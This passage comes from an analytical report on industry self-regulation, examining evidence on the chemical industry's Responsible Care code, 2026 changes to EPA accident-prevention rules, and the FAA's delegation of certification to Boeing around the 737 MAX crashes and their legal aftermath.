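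Comparing start-ups that join INPO with those that don't would be less reliable, because more careful companies may be more likely to join. Even if members did well, they would still be running plants that the NRC could close, as it closed Peach Bottom.

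## The chemical industry and whether company codes change conduct without penalties

The nuclear companies' institute, INPO, visits plants, grades them and influences what their owners pay for insurance. The American chemical industry adopted a code in 1989 with almost no such enforcement. Companies promised to follow the code and reported on their own compliance. More than 2,000 plants belonged to companies that did not join, and members' and non-members' plants alike had to report their emissions to the Toxics Release Inventory. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups, which they cannot do in nuclear power because every utility there belongs to INPO.

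### What the companies promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in the United States in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), the first major statistical study of the programme, reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Industry polls also showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so the Bhopal disaster damaged the reputations of even careful companies.

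Every member of the association had to adopt the programme. It consists of ten guiding principles, such as reporting hazards promptly to officials and the public, and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes cover emergency response and the local community, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and product stewardship (managing a product's safety from design to disposal).

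The codes prescribed practices without setting targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed a self-assessment and sent it to the association, and no outsider had to check it. The association said it would expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had expelled none, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can jointly punish one another. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". INPO, by contrast, had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

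Supporters thought the code could work without penalties because chief executives might be embarrassed in front of their peers, managers might come to share new values, and companies could learn from one another how to cut waste. Critics expected some companies to join for the good name and then do little. If outsiders can't tell members apart, a polluting company can pass as a clean one. After an accident, it can also cite its membership as evidence that it was not negligent.

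### Comparing plants of different sizes

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, because simply adding up pounds would have treated methanol like chlorine gas. Each chemical's weighting factor is one divided by the number of pounds that triggers emergency action after a spill under federal law. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

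Large plants and plants in dirty sectors also emit more, however well their owners run them. For each narrow sector in each year, King and Lenox therefore estimated how emissions vary with the number of employees:

expected emissions = a + b × employees + c × employees²

A plant's score was positive if it emitted more than this formula predicted and negative if it emitted less. The researchers then averaged the scores of each firm's plants, giving more weight to larger plants.

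Companies with the most to lose from a bad reputation were the most likely to join. They were larger, focused more on chemicals, and had names or brands that business students recognised. But members also polluted more than expected for their size and sector, and tended to operate in more polluting sectors. King and Lenox found no sign that heavy polluters rushed to join later or that cleaner companies left to avoid being associated with them.

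### Whether members improved faster

King and Lenox found that members' scores improved more slowly than non-members' from 1990 to 1996, after allowing for each firm's size, sector and how dirty it was at the start. The difference was modest, about a ninth of the typical spread in firms' yearly improvement.

The estimate also became statistically insignificant in a comparison of each firm only with itself over time. This method removes permanent differences between firms, but it estimates the code's effect only from the few firms that joined or left during those years. The estimate remained negative, so it doesn't support the idea that membership helped, and it only weakly supports the idea that membership did harm.

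The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members by turning critics' attention to companies that had not joined. However, companies were also under pressure from newly published emission figures and the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990.

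Members may also have looked dirty in 1990 partly because they measured their emissions more carefully. The dirtiest firms, like the weakest nuclear plants, would probably have improved most even without a code. King and Lenox allowed for each firm's starting level, but their main models explained less than 7 per cent of the variation in firms' improvement.

### How to allow for who joins

Because dirtier companies were more likely to join, simply comparing members with non-members could make the code appear to cause problems that its members already had. Economists often handle this with an instrumental variable, which changes a firm's chance of joining but affects the outcome only through membership.

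If an instrument affects accidents even slightly other than through membership, the estimated effect of membership can be far off. Suppose a law makes joining cheaper for 1,000 plants than for another 1,000 that are otherwise alike. In the first group, members own 500 plants and there are 20 accidents a year. In the second, members own 300 and there are 22 accidents. The first group has 200 more member-owned plants and 2 fewer accidents, so membership appears to prevent 1 accident a year per 100 member-owned plants. But if the law itself prevented one of those two accidents, for instance by bringing in more inspectors, membership prevented only half as many as it appeared to.

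Two studies from 2013 used this method on American chemical plants from 1988 to 2001. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants polluted 15.9 per cent more than comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals nearly four years of that decline. But *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent.

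| | Pollution | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 3,278 plants, 1,759 firms | 2,963 plants, 1,867 firms |
| Outcome | Toxicity-weighted pollution, as plants reported it | Work accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital |
| Instruments | Features of the firm's other plants; earlier membership of the association; how many others in the industry joined | Share of the firm's reported toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants |
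| Main assumption | These affect a plant's pollution only through membership | This share affects accidents only through membership |
| Estimated effect of membership | 15.9% more pollution | 69.3% fewer accidents |

*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution study, explains the instruments with the example of Dow Chemical. If local politicians press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes more attractive to the whole company. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant, although nobody has pressed that plant to clean up. The instruments are valid only if better methods do not spread from New Jersey to Louisiana, which is a strong assumption for a company with a central engineering staff. But if the pressure that led Dow to join also led it to clean up everywhere, the study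 would make the code look more effective than it was, so this flaw would not explain why members seem to pollute more.

Membership before 1989 is a more doubtful instrument, because long-standing members may have had older plants that were harder to clean up. The economists controlled for each plant's past pollution and checked whether their instruments gave consistent results, but instruments that share the same fault can also pass that check.

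The earlier version, which covered fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, also shows how much the answer depends on the method. A simple comparison put members about 20 per cent above non-members. With the instruments, the gap fell to between 3 and 5 per cent, which the economists could not distinguish from zero, though in some variations members polluted 7 to 9 per cent more. Membership clearly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1 per cent of members' plants. Neither version found an average reduction, so the evidence that the code failed to cut pollution is stronger than the evidence that the code increased it.

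### Problems with the accident figures

The accident study relies on a rule that required companies to control hazardous air pollutants. A firm that already had to cut these pollutants could promise to reduce pollution with little extra effort and gain publicity by joining the industry code. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the rule should not affect accidents, because burning or absorbing a gas before it leaves the chimney does not stop pressure from building up in a tank. Separate agencies also enforce the rules on air pollution and worker safety.

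That is plausible, but a firm with a large share of hazardous pollutants may also handle more dangerous chemicals, which would make the code look less effective than it was. Such a firm may also get more attention from regulators and its own engineers, which would make the code look more effective. The economists controlled for safety inspections and fines, plant size and how polluting each plant was, but they could not measure everything that makes a plant dangerous.

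Members had more accidents than non-members, so the claim that the code greatly reduced accidents depends on the model's estimate of how many accidents members would have had without it.

| Accidents per 100 plants a year | All serious accidents | Accidents related to process safety or the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 | 1.19 |
| Members, predicted with the code | 1.32 | 0.95 |
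| Members, predicted without the code | 4.31 | 6.70 |

The model predicts that without the code, members' plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members' plants did. Some difference is believable because members ran bigger and more polluting plants. But the predictions for the two columns cannot both be right, because the right-hand column counts only some of the accidents in the left-hand one, yet its predicted number without the code is higher (6.70 against 4.31). The economists estimated the two separately, and the effects are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, which is looser than the usual 5 per cent. They found no clear effect on fatal accidents.

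Compared with matched non-members' plants that had a similar estimated chance of joining, members' plants had 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, a cut of roughly 30 per cent. This matching cannot account for unmeasured hazards, so it may understate the code's effect on the more hazardous plants, but its estimate is still more plausible than the 69 per cent one.

### Why a code might prevent accidents but not pollution

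Accidents damage the company's own plant, but most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. The firm in the earlier worked example decided against a control because others would have borne most of the loss. A code without penalties might therefore work only where companies gain from following it.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a version of this explanation but do not test it. They say fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and managers can prevent many accidents just by paying more attention. Reducing pollution, however, often requires expensive equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals that plants had to report, so cutting them might earn a company nothing.

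Their figures allow a rough check of the part about accidents. They put the property damage from an accident at $26m, so preventing 2.99 accidents per 100 plants would save about $780,000 per plant a year, and preventing 0.66 about $170,000. Either sum would pay for a good deal of training and self-auditing. The $26m probably overstates the damage from accidents that barely meet the threshold for being counted, but it leaves out injuries and lost production.

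If safety saves companies this much money, though, they should have invested in it without a code. This explanation works only if managers overlooked the savings until Responsible Care drew their attention to them. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran think the code did this by requiring chief executives to sign reports and discuss safety with their peers. But the explanation could only account for members failing to cut pollution. If they polluted more, as the published study found, there must be another cause, perhaps that membership protected them from outside pressure.

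The difference could also come from the data. The two studies used different instruments, and companies estimate much of their own pollution but are unlikely to miscount deaths. If joining made a company report its emissions more honestly, its pollution would appear to rise even if its plants had not changed. The difference in who pays for accidents and who pays for pollution is a sensible explanation, but it remains a hypothesis.

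### When one company's accident lowers another's share price

Responsible Care may have helped the industry even where it did not make plants cleaner. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King examined how much one chemical company's accident lowered the share prices of others. Earlier research had found such losses in other industries. After a drug company's product recall, for example, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 per cent on average.

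Barnett and King found that the losses spreading from one chemical company's accident to other firms grew after Bhopal and shrank after the industry set up Responsible Care. Their results also suggest that members' accidents did less damage to the rest of the industry. This helps explain why companies would pay to run a programme that did not reduce their emissions.

Investors may have believed that members were safer, which would fit the accident study, or they may have expected the government to be less likely to punish the whole industry for one member's accident. Either belief would raise share prices, which reflect what investors expect companies to earn. King and Lenox had noted that fishermen must stop overfishing to save their fish, whereas a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of them.

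A successful code could also weaken the industry's motive to police itself. In the worked example, the industry body stopped wanting the control once each competitor had slightly less to lose. If Responsible Care reduced the losses that spread between firms, it also gave each firm less reason to care how the others ran their plants.

### What outside certification changed

King and Lenox concluded that codes like this probably need "informed outsiders" who can find out how a company behaves and impose a sanction. The association later brought in outsiders but gave them few means of punishing companies. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe the changes in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, an early draft of a study they published in 2019. In 1996 the association added a voluntary peer review, which did not check for legal violations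 or measure emissions. In 2002 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify members' management systems. Certification started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their audits, which they must repeat every three years.

One reason for the change was that government rules had come to cover most of the code. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that these rules covered 13 per cent of the original Responsible Care activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. On those figures, the industry adopted most of these practices as a code before the government required them. But that does not show that legislators copied the code, and OSHA's 1992 standard had other sources.

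Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. They used data from 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and compared the change in emissions at members' plants after certification began with the change at non-members' plants over the same years. This method removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes that their emissions would have followed similar paths without certification. They found the same result using several models with different assumptions.

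Accidents did not clearly change either. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same period and found no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. This result is less informative because serious accidents are rare. At the rate in the 2013 study, 400 members' plants would have about six accidents a year. Cutting that by one-third would mean only two fewer, a real improvement that could be hard to detect.

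Certification did little for emissions, which is not very surprising. Auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, and a company with such a system could still pollute heavily. Outside audits may do more in other schemes. Vidovic and colleagues' draft cites two careful studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their emissions more than uncertified plants. The American Chemistry Council modelled its certification on that standard, so the difference may come from which companies choose to get certified when certification is voluntary.

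### The federal accident rules in 2026

Unlike a trade association, the EPA can attach penalties to an audit, but its audit requirement is now in doubt. The agency's Risk Management Program covers roughly 12,000 sites that use extremely hazardous substances, according to Minovi (2026), in *EPA, "Common Sense" is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters*. Minovi, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and opposes weaker rules, notes that the EPA strengthened the programme's rules in January 2017, repealed several of the main changes in 2019 and strengthened the rules again in 2024.

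The 2024 rule added requirements for third-party audits, more thorough accident investigations and, in some cases, additional safeguards. The EPA's administrator signed it on 27 February 2024. On 12 March 2025, under a new administration, EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule. Its proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), published on 24 February 2026, would change the audit requirement and many other parts of the rule. *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (2026), by Mills and Brogdon, two lawyers who advise companies, lists third-party audits among the requirements the proposal would roll back.

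The public comment period had closed by 7 August and a final rule was due later in the year, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's briefing *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The audit duty stands unless the EPA finalizes its proposed change.

The EPA expects the proposal to save companies about $235m to $242m a year, according to the federal regulatory agenda published by OMB, the White House budget office. That is most of what the agency had expected the 2024 rule to cost. The estimate does not subtract the cost of any accidents the 2024 rule would have prevented. The EPA says it wants to remove burdens where no specific data show the current standards reduce accidents.

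The studies of Responsible Care give that argument some support, since they found that outside certification made no measurable difference. But they tested audits by an association that had never expelled a member when King and Lenox wrote, whereas the EPA can take legal action against a company that breaks its rules. A lack of data so soon after 2024 is also weak evidence about whether the audits work.

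Two other changes in 2026 reduced or delayed what the EPA requires of companies. On 25 September it published a rule that plants' operating permits need not cover the Clean Air Act's general duty to prevent dangerous releases. National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) explains that the public can petition the EPA to object to these permits, so people may lose one way of raising the general duty. The more specific accident-prevention rules remain part of the permits. National Law Review's *EPA Delays Clean Water Act Hazardous Substance Facility Response Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that in October the EPA gave companies until June 2030, instead of June 2027, to submit response plans for the worst spills of hazardous substances into water.

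If the EPA drops its audit requirement, members of the American Chemistry Council will still need certification to remain in Responsible Care. Nonmembers may have no outside auditor, and oversight of them will depend more on government inspections and on whatever checks their insurers and customers demand.

### How to separate a check from a penalty

The 2013 studies cover the same years and much of the same industry, so researchers could use existing records to analyse pollution and accidents at the same plants, with the same instruments for both. If members still had fewer accidents but more pollution, the choice of instrument would not explain the contrast. Researchers could also separate chemicals that cost a company money to release, through fines or the loss of valuable materials, from those it can release for free. If companies follow a code only when it pays, members should have cut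 releases of the costly chemicals more than comparable non-members did, and there should be little or no such difference for the others.

Certification auditors visit a company's headquarters and only a sample of its plants. If the American Chemistry Council chose the sample at random, it could compare the plants that auditors visited with others in the same companies. The comparison would show the effect of an outside check but not of a penalty, because the plants would face much the same consequences whatever the auditors found.

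If the EPA keeps third-party audits, it could use them to test directly whether the threat of penalties changes what companies do. It could audit a few hundred plants and send each company its findings, but also send the findings from a random half of the plants to its own enforcement staff. The auditors should not know in advance which plants are in that half, so that their reports stay frank. A year later, a separate team could visit all the plants and count the hazards that the companies had fixed. Any life-threatening hazard would have to be reported to the enforcement staff immediately, even though this would weaken the comparison between the two halves.

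## Aviation and who answers when a regulator relies on the firm's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which some people propose as a model for regulating AI, relies more on insiders than third-party audits of chemical plants do. Through delegation, it lets a manufacturer's own employees decide whether the company's aircraft meet FAA rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and some of the Boeing employees doing this work turned out to have known about problems the FAA had not heard of. Members of Congress, prosecutors and shareholders have since tried to hold someone accountable, with mixed results.

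### How delegation works

Federal licensing of aircraft dates to the Air Commerce Act of 1926 and now involves several certificates. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, explains the main ones.

| Certificate | What it confirms |
|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design meets the safety rules |
| Amended type certificate | A changed version of an approved design meets them |
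| Production certificate | The manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft that match the approved design |
| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate |

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA on which rules apply, then tests and analyses the design against each one. An FAA engineer, or one of the manufacturer's own engineers acting with FAA authority, must find that the evidence is good enough.

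The FAA used to appoint engineers at manufacturers individually. The manufacturer paid them, but they dealt directly with the FAA's engineers. In 2005 the agency created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises a whole unit inside the company. The company picks, pays and manages the unit's members, whom Boeing calls authorised representatives. They may approve tests, designs and production changes, and issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA sets the standards, decides which functions to delegate, audits the unit and can take any function back. Congress encouraged the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law signed 24 days before the first MAX crash.

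One reason for delegation is that the FAA has too few engineers to repeat all of Boeing's work. View from the Wing, which favours delegation, puts the FAA's certification engineers at roughly 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more. Boeing's engineers also know the aircraft best.

The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company. But when a representative delays a certificate, the people who decide his or her pay and promotion lose money. INPO has less of this problem when it accredits nuclear companies' training.

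### What Boeing and the FAA knew about the software

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots had pulled it back up.

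*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of who knew what. Democratic majority staff on the House Transportation Committee wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they received about 600,000 pages of records.

| When | What people at Boeing knew or did | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic"; four representatives knew that Boeing had this evidence | The staff found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA |
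| 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed | The staff found no evidence that the representative told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed | Hours later, FAA officials who did not know of the redesign let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2016 | A representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |
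| 2017–18 | Boeing delivered aircraft knowing that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of them | A representative who knew did not tell the FAA |

Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, so the 2012 test was important. According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, Boeing played down MCAS because calling it a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots to the MAX without simulator training.

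Some representatives raised concerns inside the company, but these went no further than Boeing's managers. In 2015, for example, one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers on the programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule.

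Delegation was only partly to blame for this. FAA officials, not Boeing's representatives, approved the change to the manual. The agency's offices failed to pass information to one another, and its managers sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, as with lightning protection on the 787. A regulator that delegated nothing would still depend on the manufacturer for test results. But the FAA had authorised the representatives to look after its interests inside Boeing, so their silence mattered more than that of other employees.

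Not every instance broke a rule. Boeing, for example, had no duty to share the 10-second test with the FAA. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations, and the House staff took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate.

### The crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser with two switches, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not that the crew had used the switches. On 29 October MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people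 on board.

The FAA's analysts then estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

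The FAA had seen signs of trouble before either crash. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing and had found that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing. Under a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12m and could have owed a further $24m, and the two most senior people in its delegated unit had to stop advocating for the company. The $12m equalled roughly five hours of Boeing's gross profit in 2018, which was nearly $20bn for the year.

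### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses for important roles in its unit. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about new systems, so a company can no longer keep something like the 10-second test to itself. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates a finding on a critical feature. The Act allows penalties against supervisors who interfere with representatives.

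The company still pays the representatives. Congress ordered a panel of experts to look at how Boeing and other manufacturers ran the units these representatives work in. In February 2024, after more than 250 interviews, the panel reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety. Boeing had reorganised its unit to give ordinary managers less power over the representatives, but the panel thought retaliation against them was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

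### The missing bolts

Boeing had another accident before the panel reported. On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737-9 MAX was climbing out of Portland, Oregon, when a door plug, which fills an unused exit, blew off at about 15,000 feet. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely.

The fuselage had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets. To reach them, Boeing's workers removed the four bolts that held the plug. They closed the plug again without putting the bolts back, and nobody recorded the removal or inspected the work. The National Transportation Safety Board, the public body that investigates accidents, blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to train and supervise its workers adequately, and found that ineffective FAA oversight had contributed.

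The FAA had taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in November 2019, and its inspectors were doing that job when this aircraft left the factory, so delegation of the final certificate cannot explain the accident. The inspectors were no better placed than Boeing's staff to notice missing bolts behind an interior panel, at least without a record that someone had opened it. More inspection during assembly might have helped, but only if an inspector had looked at this aircraft on the right day.

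The FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours and soon capped production of the MAX at 38 a month. It also audited Boeing and Spirit and identified 97 alleged failures to comply with its rules. It said it would keep the cap until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality, and in October 2025 it raised the cap to 42 a month.

A production cap can cost a manufacturer far more than a fine. Suppose each additional aircraft would earn Boeing $5m (an invented figure) and the cap keeps output four a month below what the company could manage. The cap then costs Boeing $20m a month. In September 2025 the FAA proposed a $3.1m fine for violations, some of them connected to the door plug. Under the same assumptions, the cap would cost Boeing more than that in five days. But the cap had little effect at first, because for much of 2024 Boeing could not build even the 38 a month it allowed.

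### The criminal case

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA about the MAX. The department agreed not to prosecute if the company obeyed the law for three years, paid a penalty of $243.6m and more than $2bn in compensation, and improved its compliance programme. The families' lawyer points out in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the door plug blew off two days before the three years ended.

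In May 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department, by then under a new administration, dropped its demand for a guilty plea in May 2025. Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists the terms as $444.5m more for the victims' families, a new fine of $243.6m, and $455m for compliance, safety and quality. O'Connor said the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability", but he dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no power to refuse.

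Some of the families appealed. According to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026), Boeing's lawyer told the judges that more than 60 other families supported the deal, and prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted the company. On 31 March 2026 the appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal. Only one person, a former chief technical pilot for the 737, had faced criminal charges, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

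Boeing therefore paid large sums but has no conviction, and a full public trial never tested the government's evidence. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law in the Ethiopian crash, said he did not think there could be meaningful accountability without a trial (Yamat, *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court to revive*). The prosecutors had some reason to worry about an acquittal, given what happened to the pilot. Still, under the 2021 agreement Boeing faced prosecution if it did not improve its conduct, and after deciding that Boeing had breached those terms, the government settled for another agreement.

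### What directors owe

Boeing's shareholders sued the directors personally. Boeing is registered in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, and any money they win goes to the company. Shareholders must normally ask the board to bring the case first. They can skip that step if they show that at least half of the directors could not consider the request fairly, for instance because those directors face a substantial risk of having to pay damages.

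The legal duty at issue is named after *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Directors must make an honest effort to set up a system for reporting the company's most serious risks of breaking the law to them, and they must pay attention to those reports. They are personally liable only if they knowingly neglect that duty, not if they are merely careless or wrong. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight*, a law firm's note, repeats a common description of such claims as possibly the hardest to win in company law. But in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court let one go ahead against the directors of an ice-cream maker, because food safety was "mission critical" to the business and the board had no system for overseeing it.

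Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). A&O Shearman's law firm summary, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), reports that she found the shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no reporting system of its own for airplane safety and that it had failed to respond properly to warnings, including press reports about the crashes. She let the claims against the directors proceed but dismissed those against the company's officers.

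This ruling addressed whether the allegations were good enough for a trial, but the parties settled before one took place. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5m. The settlement also provided for an independent board committee on aerospace safety, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and a board chair who was not also the chief executive.

After the door-plug accident, shareholders sued again, and this time the new arrangements protected the directors. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case on 13 August. The board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders devoted 95 pages of their complaint to warnings in the board's routine papers, but Zurn thought treating so much reporting as evidence of bad faith would punish directors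 for doing what the law is meant to encourage.

The most troubling of those warnings concerned stamping, by which workers certify that they have completed a step in building an aircraft. In 2023 managers told the board that the number of false or mistaken stamps had stayed steady since 2021 and that their remedies had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn called this a risk that management was working on and did not see it as a sign that directors had to intervene. The missing records of removed parts were closer to the cause of the accident, but the shareholders had not shown that the board knew about the FAA's complaints about them.

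Zurn's two decisions are consistent. Directors have a duty to try to oversee safety. The board allegedly hadn't tried before the crashes, but by 2023 it had. Courts have good reason not to require more, since a judge is badly placed to decide how many aircraft a factory should build. But this lets a board receive bad news for three years and watch management fail to fix the problems, without its directors facing personal liability. Weil Gotshal (2021), another law firm, advised boards to document their safety oversight because shareholders can demand the records. This is good advice for directors and produces useful evidence, but it might also lead boards to care more about the records than about the safety of the aircraft.

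### Safety management systems and the final signature

Much of the board's information came from Boeing's safety management system, a continuous routine for finding hazards, assessing the risks, putting controls in place and checking whether they work. In a settlement with the FAA that took effect in 2016, Boeing had promised to set one up. The 2020 Act required the FAA to make such systems mandatory for manufacturers, and the FAA did so in a rule of April 2024, which gave existing manufacturers until May 2027 to comply. This is management-based regulation, like that used in chemical plants, and it has the same weakness. Boeing's system found the stamping problem in good time, but that alone did not solve it. The expert panel also reported that many employees did not understand how the system was meant to work.

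The FAA is again relying more on Boeing. In February 2022, it had taken over issuing the final airworthiness certificates for the 787 as well, because of production defects. View from the Wing reports that the FAA considered returning this job to Boeing in August 2023, before the door plug blowout. It also reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind the plan, which for the 787 was based on only three inspections.

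In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could again issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the FAA, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA rend à Boeing l’autorité de certifier la navigabilité* (2026). On 20 July 2026 Boeing began issuing all the certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA said that eight months of data showed "comparable production quality findings" whoever issued the certificate, and that its inspectors could now spend more time earlier in the production process.

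Having the FAA and the company check aircraft in alternating weeks was a sensible test, and much better than three inspections. The aircraft were similar and came from the same factories, so a large difference between the two sides' findings would have been hard to attribute to the aircraft. The missing bolts suggest the FAA is right to care more about the assembly line than the final signature.

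The result is still weaker evidence than it sounds. If each aircraft had ten defects at the final check, and Boeing's staff and the FAA's each found three, their findings would be comparable even though both had missed seven. Boeing's representatives also knew that the FAA would compare their work with its own, a comparison it no longer makes every other week. In the same month that the alternation began, the FAA had proposed the $3.1m fine, partly because Boeing had interfered with the independence of safety officials.

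Boeing already has a better way to test inspectors. In its Gold Coin programme, it deliberately leaves objects in unfinished aircraft to see whether anyone finds them. The FAA could plant harmless defects in the same way and record where each one is, so that staff can remove any that the inspectors miss. If Boeing's representatives found 80 per cent and the FAA's inspectors found 85, letting Boeing's representatives sign the certificates again would look reasonable. If both found 30 per cent, who signs would matter much less than how they inspect.

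### Reporting without punishment

Other parts of aviation use internal governance more successfully. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

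The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the programme in 1976 and runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports.

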